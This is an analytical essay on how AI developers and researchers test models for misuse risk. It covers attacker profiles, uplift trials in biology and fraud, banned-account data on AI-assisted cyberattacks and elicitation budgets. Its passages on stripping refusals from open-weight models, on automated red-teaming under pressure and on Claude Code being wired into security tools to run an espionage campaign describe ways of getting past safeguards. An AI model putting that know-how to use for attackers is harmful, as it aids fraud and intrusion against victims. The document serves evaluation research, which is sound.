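The profiles of the clerk and the gang show where the tests for each should differ. The gang is Zhang's example of a small criminal group, adapted to the bank scenario and given its own servers. Zhang designed the attributes for weapons and cyberattacks, but they also fit fraud fairly well.

| | Payments clerk | Gang of five |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Advanced |
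| Domain knowledge | Skilled | Aware |
| Organisation | Alone | Group with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Restricted access through his job | Its own servers and software |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | More than six months | Up to a week |
| **Time limit of the test** | Many sessions, spread over weeks | One week, with five people working at once |
| **Attempts** | Many with the chatbot, one at the bank | Thousands with both |
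| **Tools** | An ordinary chat app and the bank's manuals | Paid access to the model, AI agents and custom software |
| **People who play the attacker** | Former payments staff | Programmers who have never worked in a bank |

No developer is likely to run a test for six months, so any practical test of the clerk will be too short. Spreading out the sessions helps, because the people playing him can think between sessions, but the result is still a minimum estimate of what he could do. Zhang adds that people spend the first part of a test getting used to the set-up. A patient attacker would have got past that stage long before the crime, so timing should start after a period of practice. A one-week limit is realistic for the gang, and a longer one would overstate what it can do.

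The number of attempts can matter more than the time limit. If a model produces a workable plan with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5%, an attacker with one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 99.4% of the time. The gang is close to the second case, since it loses almost nothing when a customer ignores a fake message. The clerk seems close to the first, because he would lose his job and probably his freedom if a theft failed.

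But the clerk knows the bank, so he can ask the chatbot for twenty plans, discard the ones he knows won't work and try only the best. If he always recognises a workable plan, his chance of having one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, though he still makes only one attempt at the bank. The gang can't judge a plan without trying it. Domain knowledge can therefore replace attempts, and a tester who allows the clerk only one question because he has only one chance at the bank would badly underestimate him. Real gains from extra attempts are often smaller than the formula gives, because a model that fails for the same reason every time doesn't improve with repetition.

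The choice of tools can reverse a test's result. In a RAND study, people attempted hacking challenges with help from AI. Most struggled, and the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that its researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Newer models may account for part of the difference, but a company that had tested only the chat window would have concluded that novices gain little. At that price the clerk could use an agent too, so the table's entry for his tools may soon be out of date.

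### Attackers in developers' policies

Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The most specific comes from Magic, a company that builds programming models. It describes someone who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate and can use three months and $1 million worth of computing. Amazon's example of a "moderately skilled" cyber attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Several others use terms such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without saying what resources or skills they mean.

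All twelve have at least published a policy. Zhang notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have mostly not made disclosures of this kind, although they have the least control over a model after release.

The four best-known developers describe attackers as follows. The wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from Zhang's collection, and the rest from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

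| Developer and policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. For new kinds of weapon, teams with moderate resources and expert support. | No attacker |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill, and well-resourced groups of high skill | No attacker. The scenarios compare cost and time with what is feasible without advanced AI. |
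| OpenAI, May 2026 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, and experts | Small organisations in the middle risk tier, no attacker in the top one |

OpenAI has two policies in force. It wrote the one in the table to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. When it published this policy, OpenAI (2026) said that the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach. It was still using the older framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its Astra model.

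OpenAI has good reason to leave the attacker out of its definition of the top cyber tier. A model reaches this tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. If the model does all the skilled work, the user's skill no longer matters, but their money and time still do, because someone has to pay for the computing and decide how long to continue.

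Meta goes furthest in turning a description into a test, at least when it tests safeguards. It assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" and matches their abilities to the way it releases the model. If people can reach the model only through Meta's service, the assumed attacker uses the best known prompting methods. If people can download the model or train it further, the attacker can also change its behaviour through training. A tester can work out from this which attacks to try, but not from a label such as "moderate skill".

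Meta, by contrast, allows the same number of tries whatever the attacker. It first screens a model on simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower. If the challenges were all equally hard and the tries independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single try would solve about 40% of the challenges in ten tries, and Meta would test it no further for these attacks. An attacker who made fifty tries at each challenge would solve about 92% with the same model. The real challenges vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a verdict can depend on an unstated assumption about the attacker's patience and budget. A profile can also help testers decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, but it can't settle that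 larger question by itself.

Zhang proposes that companies describe attackers by all six attributes in their policies and state in each model's report how the tests reflected them. An independent body would check both and keep a public register. Readers could then easily spot gaps, such as a lack of tests for a patient insider with no money. Attackers could also see these gaps, and Zhang allows some details to be withheld from the public.

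### Does skill predict danger?

Most of these descriptions rank attackers by skill or resources, which assumes that skill and resources are related to risk. There is little evidence for or against this assumption. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a RAND study for the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a "significant gap" in knowledge of how the risk is spread across attackers, particularly those below expert level.

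Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose these from a larger set of such accounts because it knew enough about what they had done. It summarised each account's activity and matched the actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

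The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, on the reasoning that an attack missing any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that an account would still stand out when one part was absent or unknown.

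On an invented scale of 0 to 10 for each part, a man with clear criminal intent might get 8 for threat, 9 because the model helps him build working malicious software, and 0 because he has no known victim. Multiplying these gives 0, which hides the case, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. However, adding can give very different cases the same total, since an account with 6, 6 and 5 also reaches 17. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and, as the team acknowledges, doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

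Technical skill is part of the score, so the team removed it from the score before measuring how well it predicted the rest. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 59% of the more skilled half of the accounts would also be in the upper half for the rest of the score, compared with 50% by chance.

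Other familiar signs were no better guides to an account's score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its score. The choice of product made no detectable difference, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. The stage of the attack at which people used the model was a better clue. Most accounts used it mainly for preparation. The 54 that used it to extend their reach inside a network they had already entered scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Part of that gap comes from the scoring itself, because Anthropic gives such activity a high weight.

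The link with skill may be weak because attackers now get much of their skill from the model. The median account used 16 different techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a well-funded and mature operation five years ago. The range of techniques no longer distinguishes a beginner from an expert when a beginner can get the same range from the model.

Other explanations limit what the figure of 0.28 can prove. The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and it could be missing the most dangerous skilled attackers, who may hide better or prefer an open-weight model that no company monitors. The score also counts how much the model contributed, and skilled people often need less help, so an expert could be more dangerous than a beginner and still get a similar score. Finally, Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own users, partly with its own detection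 systems, so an outside team might rank the accounts differently. The result doesn't show that skill is unimportant, but it is a good reason not to choose test attackers by skill alone.

### More risk, or better detection

The share of accounts in the study with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks and that their activity carries more risk.

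The figures do not directly support the claim about numbers, because they are shares of a selected group. The claim about risk is more plausible, but better detection could produce the same rise, and the team accepts that it may have contributed. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 accounts in the first period, 33 of them medium risk or higher. If attackers then behaved exactly as before, but an improved detector found an additional 52 accounts at medium risk or higher, the share would rise from 33% to 56% (85 of 152). Better models could also raise the scores without any change in the attackers, because the score includes the model's contribution.

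The team cites a modest shift from preparation towards work inside victims' networks as evidence that the change is real. Yet the most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Such a small shift in behaviour seems insufficient to explain a jump of 23 percentage points. Many accounts may have been just below the line between low and medium risk, so a slight increase in their scores could have moved a large number of them across it. Average scores for each half-year would help to settle this. For now, the rise is a reason for concern but a weak basis for estimating how fast the threat is growing.

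### The campaign with an ordinary profile

One attacker in the study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and first reported on in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The number of techniques it used, which is the usual measure, did not set it apart. It used 30, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

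According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 differed from most attackers in how it combined the techniques. Most attackers asked the model for parts of an attack, such as a piece of code, and did the rest themselves. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to existing security-testing software and had the model carry out the steps. The model used the results to select the next step and continued through many stages of the attack on its own.

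MITRE ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do at each step. It covered every individual action in the study, because human intruders had done the same things before, but it did not record who or what chose the next step. If two gangs defrauded a bank's customers by writing messages, answering replies and collecting payments, one with twenty employees and the other with software that did everything, their lists of techniques would be identical. Yet the automated gang could take on a thousand times as many victims overnight. Kill chains have the same weakness. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE and working on ways to detect this kind of automation.

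The score probably reflects more than automation, because the campaign also succeeded against important targets, which counts towards impact. A single case can't show how much each factor mattered.

Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they get AI to run an operation, and no longer in technical skill. But someone had to build the software that let Claude Code run the GTG-1002 campaign, and building software around a model defines the "advanced" tier of Zhang's first attribute. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence against ranking attackers by hacking skill than against ranking them by skill with AI. Skill with AI may not separate attackers for long either. Once someone shares such software freely, it becomes a public resource, which Zhang counts as the lowest tier of infrastructure. A person in the bottom tier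 of all six attributes could then attempt an automated attack.

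## How the kind of test changes the answer

Even when testers have settled on an attacker, the same model can look dangerous in one kind of test and nearly harmless in another. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions on bank fraud. A retired fraud investigator plays the attacker for a week and gets a workable plan from the model, but one she could have written herself. Then 200 volunteers try to talk actors into making a payment. Three of the 100 who use the model succeed, compared with two of the 100 who don't. Depending on the test, the company could truthfully report high ability, no benefit to an expert or a small gain for beginners.

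### Questions, experts and volunteers

Most tests for misuse take one of these three forms, which Zhang calls automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, software gives the model questions or tasks and grades the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions that specialists wrote about practical problems in their work. Such tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run many of them on every version of a model. They also have well-known faults. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that a model may have seen the answers during training, or may score well because the longest option tends to be the right one. The tests also involve no attacker, so the score reflects how the model would help someone who asks exactly the right question and can use whatever answer comes back.

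A red team adds a person who follows up, rephrases and tries again, so the result depends on who that person is. According to Zhang, Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but can't produce truly novel insights. That limit matters to an expert, but a beginner probably has less use for novel insights than for an explanation of why his last attempt failed.

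In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to some participants, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Only this method measures uplift directly, because it includes people who work without the model. But it is slow and expensive, and the participants are law-abiding volunteers.

| Test | Attacker it stands in for | Part of the threat design it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
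| Automated questions | Someone who asks perfect questions and understands every answer | The model's knowledge at single points on the route | The attacker's skill, follow-up questions, other sources of help |
| Automated multi-step tasks | Someone who sets a goal and leaves the work to the model | One stretch of the route, with the model working alone | Human help along the way, real defences, the choice of target |
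| Expert red team | A skilled attacker with the team's knowledge and time | The way of using AI, and as much of the route as the team can plan | Beginners, and usually a comparison group without the model |
| Randomised trial | People like the participants | The attacker and the way of using AI, on the chosen tasks | Criminal motive, the rest of the route, models released later |

### Two biology trials

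Two trials published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a physical laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions for five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

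The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. Nine successes in total are too few to show that models don't help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rate of the group without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

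The team afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. These results most naturally suggest a modest benefit, but a pooled analysis chosen after a disappointing result deserves less weight than the planned one.

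The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues report that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect among 57 novices who worked only at computers. (This Zhang did not write the attacker taxonomy.) The novices took on questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The result is usually summarized as a fourfold gain in accuracy, but that figure reflects the odds of a correct answer, which rose 4.16-fold (95% interval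 2.63 to 6.87). The design was weaker than Hong's in one respect, because only 47 participants were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern.

Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the trials. From a baseline of 5% accuracy, even the bottom of the second trial's interval means an increase of about 2.4 times, which is close to the top of Hong's range. More likely, the trials tested different parts of the route to harm. The novices at computers had to find out what to do, and the novices in the laboratory also had to do it. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work. On one task, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often supplied wrong details.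 The scoring also differed, since a benchmark gives credit for each correct answer, while Hong's main outcome required success at all three core tasks.

One benchmark in the computer trial suggests that much of the models' large effect came from helping people find the right knowledge, and that an attacker who already had that knowledge would gain less. For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the research paper that the task was based on. People without models scored 0.58 and people with models 0.53, a difference too small to be meaningful. The result is shaky, though, because the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

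Neither trial shows how much a 2026 model would help. Both relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with newer ones. Scaling up the old results by the newer models' gains on benchmarks would also be a mistake. In the computer trial, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 alone and the assisted novices scored 0.25, so the novices were using only about half of what the models could do. If newer models need less from their users, or users get more practice, uplift could grow faster than the models' scores. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

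### Fraud by script

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested a threat much closer to the bank's. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, written with law enforcement and policy experts. Each script follows the crime through six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with two prompts at each stage. The team wrote versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, one with them, and an organised group, each in both openly criminal and innocent-sounding wording. Running the scripts on 14 models under different settings gave 20,088 evaluations.

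Another model, GPT-4.1, used criteria developed with the experts to grade each reply from 1 to 6 on how directly a criminal could use it and on how far it went beyond what a web search would find. On the first scale, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning material ready for use. The share of ready-to-use replies rose to 22.5% for two open-weight models that had been further trained to remove their safeguards. Requests with innocent wording got more help than those with openly criminal wording.

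Refusals explain part of the low scores but probably not all of them, since over three-quarters of replies from the two unguarded models also did not provide ready-to-use material. Those two models may also have been less capable than the best of the guarded models.

The type of attacker made almost no difference to how usable the replies were. On the scale of the team's statistical analysis, the gap between the most and least helpful models was 4.82, and the gap between types of attacker was 0.35. But the test could hardly have shown that skill matters in fraud, because all the prompts were fixed in advance. An organised group could not respond to a weak answer by asking a better question, or by asking thirty times. The results apply to criminals who read from a script and make little effort to get around safeguards.

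The grades also measure only how useful each reply is, so they would miss the extra victims a swindler could find by sending more letters of the same quality. The paper concludes only that models add relatively little by providing information when nobody works hard to defeat their safeguards. The abstract that Mai and colleagues published on the institute's website concludes more broadly that "current risks from text-generation models are relatively minimal", which is more than a test of scripted questions can support.

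### From ability to use

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to researchers treating success on hacking challenges as evidence of risk. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps a little in estimating the frequency. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little skill and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

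Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Studies had repeatedly shown that language models write such messages well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre received no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. A separate industry count fell suddenly that spring, which the group behind it attributes to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails was apparently not what held phishers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincingly a model writes emails measure a quality that many scammers don't want.

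The objection to the method holds up well, but the evidence of low adoption is dated. Anthropic has since banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity, and most of them used its programming agent. A steady number of reports also doesn't show whether each message now earns more. And Herley's scammer has less reason to deter anyone once a model can hold the conversations for him. Low adoption of one tool is therefore weak evidence about whether the next will be adopted.

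Adoption and impact are also hardest to study before an attack has happened, which is when a developer has to decide whether to release a system. Goldstein and Sastry organise the evidence around three questions about a given system and misuse.

* **Plausibility:** can the system do it at all, even once? Red teams usually answer this. The system needn't complete the harmful task itself, since success at a similar harmless task may be enough to make the misuse plausible.
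* **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply can it do it, compared with other tools? Benchmarks, experiments and cost models belong here. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often.
* **Observed use:** do people actually do it? The evidence comes from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

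Observed use can overturn the results of the other two kinds of test. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts correctly expected misuse but were wrong about who would misuse it and why.

Plausibility tests show that an attempt's chance of success is above zero, and performance tests narrow down that chance. An estimate of harm also requires the number of attempts, which neither kind of test measures. When a threat has no history, a developer can therefore learn whether an attack would probably work, but has little evidence about whether anybody will try it. Goldstein and Sastry suggest structured forecasting by experts as one way to estimate this, but concede that its record is mixed.

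A lack of recorded cases helps less than it seems to. If five people have tried something and each had a 10% chance of being noticed, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five went unnoticed. The framework also cannot supply a threat that is missing from the list.

### A path tested link by link

No single test covers a whole threat design, so a natural response is to test each part and put the results side by side. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a path with three steps: what a model knows, whether its refusals hold under pressure, and how usable its answers are once it complies. It tests 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. The knowledge test has 3,773 multiple-choice questions. In the refusal test, an automated red team pursues 298 scenarios, pressing harder over five rounds of conversation. The last test has 200 open-ended requests and records how often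 the model gives nothing and how severe its answers are when it answers.

The three scores were only loosely related. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores but scored 90 and 60 out of 100 for resisting pressure. Models that resisted well did not give milder answers when they complied. A regulator with only one score would have a poor idea of the other two, which is a good reason to measure all three.

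Jin and colleagues refuse to add the scores up, because the links use different units. They do multiply the two numbers in the last one:

expected harm = (1 − share of requests that get nothing) × average severity of the answers

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request, with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100, so its expected harm is 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not answer 10.5% of requests, but the answers it gave averaged 77.1, so its expected harm is 69.0. Despite the similar totals, a persistent attacker might well prefer the second model, because he can ask again after a refusal. The scores are suitable only for ranking models, because the automated judge rated answers about 18 points more severe on average than three human experts did.

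Testing the links separately doesn't show how they are related. Suppose two models each know half the steps of a bank fraud, and each refuses half of all requests about it. Multiplying the averages suggests that a swindler would get a quarter of the steps from either model. But if one refuses exactly the requests it could have answered, he gets nothing from it, and if the other refuses only the requests it couldn't have answered, he gets half. FUSE can't distinguish these cases because it uses different questions for each link. The team chose this design because a model that nearly always refuses would leave too few answers to grade.

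Small gains at each step can also combine into a large one. If a model makes each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain becomes 2.7 times as likely to succeed, though evaluators who test each step separately might dismiss each gain as modest. Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying the gains can also overestimate the total effect. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold gain for their whole core sequence, slightly below the figure for a single typical task, perhaps because the same able people tend to succeed at every step. Participants in their trial also did not have to carry their own work from one step to the next, so an early mistake could not spoil the later steps.

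FUSE evaluates only the text a model produces, so it doesn't cover physical work or long-running AI agents. It also scores each model as if an attacker would use only that one. The novices in the computer trial had several models and could check one against another. A scammer could learn the subject from a knowledgeable model that refuses to write the final message, then get the message from an open-weight model that knows much less but never refuses.

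## How hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities

Two teams can give the same model the same test and report very different scores because one team worked harder to get good answers out of it. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of common software flaws in a benchmark. Another team gave the model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

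Such gaps also occur with newer models. Anthropic reports one in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results released with the model in February 2026. On one automated test of AI research skills, the model performed more than twice as well in an experimental set-up as in the company's standard one.

### From one question to further training

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which methods such as better prompts and tools improved a finished model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing. The table also includes further training as a method, and lists the methods roughly in order of how much they require of an attacker.

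| Level | At the bank | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Ask a chatbot once for a letter from the bank | Anyone with an account |
| Better prompts | Split the job into steps and supply genuine letters as examples | Anyone with some practice and enough knowledge of banking to spot a bad answer |
| Tools and surrounding software | Connect the model to web search, or to a program that plans the work and checks it | Programmers, and anyone who can rent a ready-made agent |
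| Repeated attempts | Ask fifty times and keep the best answer | Patient people, and anyone with software to do the asking, if they can recognise a good answer |
| More inference compute | Let the model work on one problem for hours | People with money, since the cost rises with every problem |
| Further training | Change the model itself so that it stops refusing or knows more about fraud | Experts with data and a large budget, but also anyone who downloads a model that an expert has already changed |

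Different attackers would gain from different levels of elicitation. The payments clerk may get more from careful prompting than the gang of five would, because he knows what a genuine payment instruction looks like. The gang would do better with software.

Further training depends most on how a developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer decides who may train it and on what data. Anthropic, for example, filters the data customers submit for training and checks whether the trained model has lost its safeguards. Nobody can enforce such checks on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

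A single expert can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and publish the result, and people have already done this with many such models. A scammer who can't program can then benefit from further training by downloading the modified model. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore assume that even a beginner will use a version that doesn't refuse. Teaching a model new skills is harder than removing its refusals, because it takes good data and much more computing power.

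### What a larger budget buys

Testers usually limit a model's inference compute, the computing it uses while working on a problem. They measure this in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Many published tests set a low limit and accept only one answer, so a model that fails may simply have run out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. Their study for the UK's AI Security Institute covers 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six of these on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two hacking benchmarks. Ten models attempted the first hacking benchmark, a set of 71 separate challenges, and five attempted the second, a simulated 32-step attack on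 a company's network.

Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, though a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model had ten runs at each task. In five, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

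The table compares the results with the budgets that published tests normally use. For the two programming benchmarks, it uses the top of the published range as the usual budget. The column for a tenfold increase is calculated from the study's figures.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain for each tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
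|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Three of six, with or without feedback |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Two of six with feedback, one without |
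| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Hacking challenges | No comparison | 50 million | No comparison | No comparison | All ten |
| Simulated network attack | No comparison | 100 million | No comparison | No comparison | Three of five |

The average gains are hard to compare because some budgets grew far more than others. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by little more than a third. Dividing each gain by the logarithm of the increase puts the benchmarks on one scale. For TerminalBench this gives

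1.26 / log₁₀(10 / 7.3) ≈ 9 points for each tenfold increase

On that scale, its scores rise with extra tokens almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, although the raw gains look very different. The growth can't continue at this rate forever, since no score can pass 100%.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off when a model gains less than one point per tenfold increase at the end of the tested range. By that standard, none of the ten models had levelled off on the hacking challenges, so every score there is a minimum. Two of the five models in the simulated network attack had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed a large share of the steps.

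Newer models got further with large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens. A developer who tests every new model at the same small budget may therefore understate its progress, and by more with each generation.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting a model answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On three of the five benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded. Some attackers get feedback automatically, because they can run their hacking code and see whether it works, but the clerk gets none from the bank until it's too late to try again.

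The team scored the runs without feedback leniently, counting a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even though the model was given no indication of which one was. This count is fair for someone like the clerk, who can pick the workable plan out of twenty, but too high for a beginner who takes the last answer. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

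A tester also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the full budget into ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. Long mathematical problems probably need more work than a tenth of the budget allows.

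### Reading the curve for a particular attacker

Plotting a model's score against the tester's budget shows what attackers with different budgets could achieve, which a single score can't do. The low end of the curve shows what someone could get from a short session with an ordinary account, so a model that does well there could help many would-be attackers. The high end shows what a well-funded group could get, and a model that succeeds only there is, for now, mainly useful to attackers with money.

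Suppose a million tokens cost $5. A run of 100,000 tokens then costs 50 cents, and a run of 100 million costs $500. The clerk, with $300 to spend, could afford 600 small runs but no large ones, while the gang could make 100 large runs for $50,000. If the price fell to a tenth, the clerk could afford six large runs. The high end of today's curve therefore also roughly predicts what poorer attackers may be able to do later.

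Testing at the high end costs more than attacking, because a tester has to cover every task. At the hypothetical price of at most $250 per run, giving one model five runs at each of the 71 hacking challenges would cost up to about $89,000. An attacker who needs only one of those break-ins would pay only for the runs at that challenge.

Even these budgets give only minimum estimates of ability. The team used the same simple software for every model and did not tune it to each benchmark. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model was repeating itself, with tokens still unused. A person might have suggested a new direction. The FrontierMath result is also fragile, because the study used only 12 of its problems, and the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved per model.

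### OpenAI's worst-case training

Unlike giving a model more tokens, training it further changes the model itself. In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release the open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. The team assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and gave others extra training in the two subjects.

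The testers compared the modified model's results with those of OpenAI's o3, which people could use only through the company and which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level in both subjects. This comparison showed how dangerous the modified model was in absolute terms. The testers also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, to see whether the release would give attackers anything they didn't already have.

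In biology, the training raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

The training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor use of time. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

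Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and decided that even the modified model did not reach "High". OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give those models the same malicious training. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. The company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the "High" level may not have been far above o3.

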